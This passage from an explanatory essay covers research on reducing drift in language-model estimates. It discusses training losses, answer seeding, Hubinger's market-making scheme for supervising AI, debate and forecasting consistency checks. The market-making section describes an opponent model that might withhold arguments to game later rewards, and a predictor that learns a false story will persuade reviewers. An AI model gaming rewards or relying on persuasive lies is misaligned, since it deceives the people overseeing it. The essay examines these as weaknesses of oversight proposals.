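Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the remaining drift is at most a constant times the square root of the remaining mismatch. In their tests, this training greatly reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Drift also fell on benchmarks they hadn't used for training.

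Their other method, answer seeding, requires no training. They ask the model the question in the ordinary way up to five times, in separate conversations, and put the answers at the start of the list. The model then continues the list. Seeding also reduced drift, and combining it with training reduced drift most. With five seed answers, Llama's accuracy on the commonsense questions returned to its level when asked directly.

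Seeding brings the later answers closer to the model's ordinary ones, while the loss brings the early answers closer to the later ones. Llama's later answers were much less accurate without seeds, so the loss might reduce accuracy if used alone. With seeds, the trained model was about as accurate as the original, but the main results don't include its accuracy without them.

The effect on calibration was mixed. The table shows Llama's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

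| Method | Broad knowledge | School science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Five seeds, no extra training | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| One seed and the loss | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Five seeds and the loss | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Combining five seeds with the loss improved calibration on all three tests. Seeding alone reduced drift but made calibration much worse on the commonsense questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct. The loss contains no correct answers, so it cannot distinguish a sound later belief from a mistaken one.

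### Training against an opponent

The methods so far use revisions that happen to occur in the training data. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed having a second model, the opponent, search for revisions. The first model, M, predicts what a person will think about a question once the process is over. The opponent then writes a text intended to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The two models alternate until M's predictions stop changing. The person reads all the texts and gives a final opinion, which serves as M's training label. After training, the developers keep M and discard the opponent.

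Hubinger compares M's prediction to a price. Suppose M gives a 60% chance that a reviewer will eventually approve the early payment. A share that pays 1 if the reviewer approves then costs 0.60, and a share that pays 1 if the reviewer disapproves costs 0.40. A trader with a text that would raise the chance of approval to 80% can buy approval shares, show the reviewer the text, and expect a profit of 0.20 / 0.60, or 33%. A text that lowered the chance to 30% would make a disapproval share worth 0.70, for an expected profit of 75%. The trader can profit this way as long as some available text would change the reviewer's mind.

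In the intended equilibrium, M's first prediction equals the opinion the person would hold after reading every relevant argument. M would then answer new questions immediately, without an opponent or a reader. This resembles the logical inductor, which has to anticipate its traders when it sets prices. However, the opponent chooses what the person reads, so it is more like an advocate than like the next document in a file. M can learn to anticipate arguments that follow from information it already has, such as the combined effect of clauses 12, 87 and 301, but not the contents of a document that only the opponent has read.

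The opponent also has to optimize only for its immediate reward, or it might hold information back to earn more in later rounds. For example, it could first use a weak argument to raise the prediction from 0.60 to 0.80, then produce the clause that lowers it to 0.30. The prediction would move by 0.70 in total, compared with 0.30 if the opponent had produced the clause at once. Hubinger thinks it would be easier to check that a model isn't planning several steps ahead than to check how far ahead it plans.

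A more basic objection is that M learns the effect of persuasive arguments, even if they are bad ones. Suppose the early payment breaks the client's instructions, but a false story about a waiver would convince nine reviewers in ten, and no reply would undo its effect. M will learn to give approval a probability of 0.90 from the start, and its estimate won't drift because it has correctly predicted that the story will work. Hubinger accepts that his proposal could have such equilibria. He hopes to make them less likely by letting later versions of the opponent question and inspect the version that told the story. An opponent that exposed a lie would change the prediction substantially and earn a large reward, but this works only if exposing the lie is easier than getting reviewers to believe it.

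Hubinger developed market making from debate, a way to supervise AI systems that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In debate, two models take turns making short statements, and a person judges which model gave the most true and useful information. Hubinger argues that market making should come closer to a person's settled opinion, because the opponent can raise any convincing argument, while a debate covers only the positions that the two sides defend.

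Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that debate can settle harder questions with the same amount of reading. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the person can check only one addition at a time. In a debate, one side can state the total and the subtotals for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal or the addition must be wrong, and the other side can point to the error. After about ten halvings, the person needs to check only one number. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claimed subtotal, so the opponent has to show about a thousand additions.

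Hubinger answered that the opponent could cite M's predictions for the two halves. If M is already reliable on shorter lists, the person only needs to add its two answers. Shah objected that M might justify one wrong answer by citing another that relied on the first. This is unlikely when adding a list of numbers, because every step leads to a shorter list, but questions about what an ideal judge would approve of don't always break down into simpler ones.

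Shah also doubted that training would reach the equilibrium. Once M predicts perfectly, the opponent gets no reward. If the opponent chose its arguments at random, M could no longer predict what the person would read, and the opponent would get some reward in each round. Hubinger replied that a short-sighted opponent, the kind he wants, wouldn't adopt such a policy, but he agreed that developers don't yet know how to guarantee that an opponent is short-sighted in this way.

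Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with existing language models. They used prompts instead of training and had no human reader. In each test, the same model played both M and the opponent. M gave a probability for a claim, the opponent argued against it, and M gave a new probability, up to ten times. The researchers then compared the accuracy of M's first and last judgments on questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

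The seven Qwen3 models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the dataset. The GPT and Llama models gained less on average, and both groups became slightly less accurate on questions about justice. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of 16 models and five datasets. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

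These results suggest that some models answer better after considering objections. But Gho and colleagues never trained M on its final judgments, so the results don't show whether a model can learn to give the better answer first. Their process stops once M's last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other, even if they are still drifting in one direction. A model that moved from 0.50 to 0.60 and then 0.70 would count as having reached an equilibrium.

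### Consistency without accuracy

A model can easily stop drifting without giving better estimates, although all of this work assumes that removing drift improves an estimate. For example, a model that always gives 0.60 never drifts, and it is even calibrated if the ideal judge would approve 60% of payments.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of making a model's forecasts more consistent. One of their ten checks applies conservation of expected evidence to a model's forecasts about pairs of related events. They also built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent with each other. It more often passed the checks they had used to adjust it, but it didn't reliably do better on other checks or forecast events more accurately.

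Forecasters that were more consistent overall tended to be more accurate, though Paleka and colleagues attribute part of this to better models being better at both. For the expected-evidence check alone, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that gives 50% for everything passes this check and two others. They suggest training against an opponent that chooses the checks a model is likely to fail. This would make constant answers less successful, but a model with a coherent but mistaken picture of the world could still pass.

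A model can also respond sensibly to every document and give consistent estimates of the wrong verdict. Suppose developers train it on the decisions of a clerk who is more lenient than the ideal judge. The model may learn to predict the clerk perfectly and show no drift, like the earlier model whose estimates of V were 0.15 too high at every stage. More training on the clerk's decisions will only make the model reproduce the clerk's leniency more reliably.

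The developers therefore need some verdicts from a better source than the clerk, such as a panel that investigates each payment thoroughly. They should choose the payments at random from those the model will handle, because auditing only disputed payments could make a mistake the model learned from such payments look correct. With 400 audited files, chance would typically shift the model's measured average error by about 0.02, so an error of 0.15 would be obvious. The panel isn't an ideal judge either. If it overlooks something in every case, the model will learn to overlook it too, and neither the audit nor a test for drift will reveal the mistake.

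Once the final estimate has this kind of support, training for consistency can improve the earlier ones. Suppose the developers have 500 investigated files and 50,000 others that arrived in stages but have no verdict. With the investigated files alone, they can determine the opening estimate to within about 0.022. If they use the investigated files to learn the estimate after each kind of document, and all the files to learn how often each kind occurs, the margin of error falls to about 0.019. Getting the same improvement from investigations alone would take about 165 more of them. The gain is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the verdicts, and files without verdicts can't reduce it.

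The gain is larger when the opening estimate contains an error that more data of the same kind wouldn't remove. For example, if a model lowers its estimate for blanks in a file, its opening estimates will stay too low until someone trains it on incomplete files or corrects those estimates for the upward drift.

Before making this correction, developers should use the audited files to find out which estimate is wrong. If the later estimate is wrong, for example because the model's reasoning has skewed it, they should train that estimate on the panel's verdicts or use the earlier one instead.
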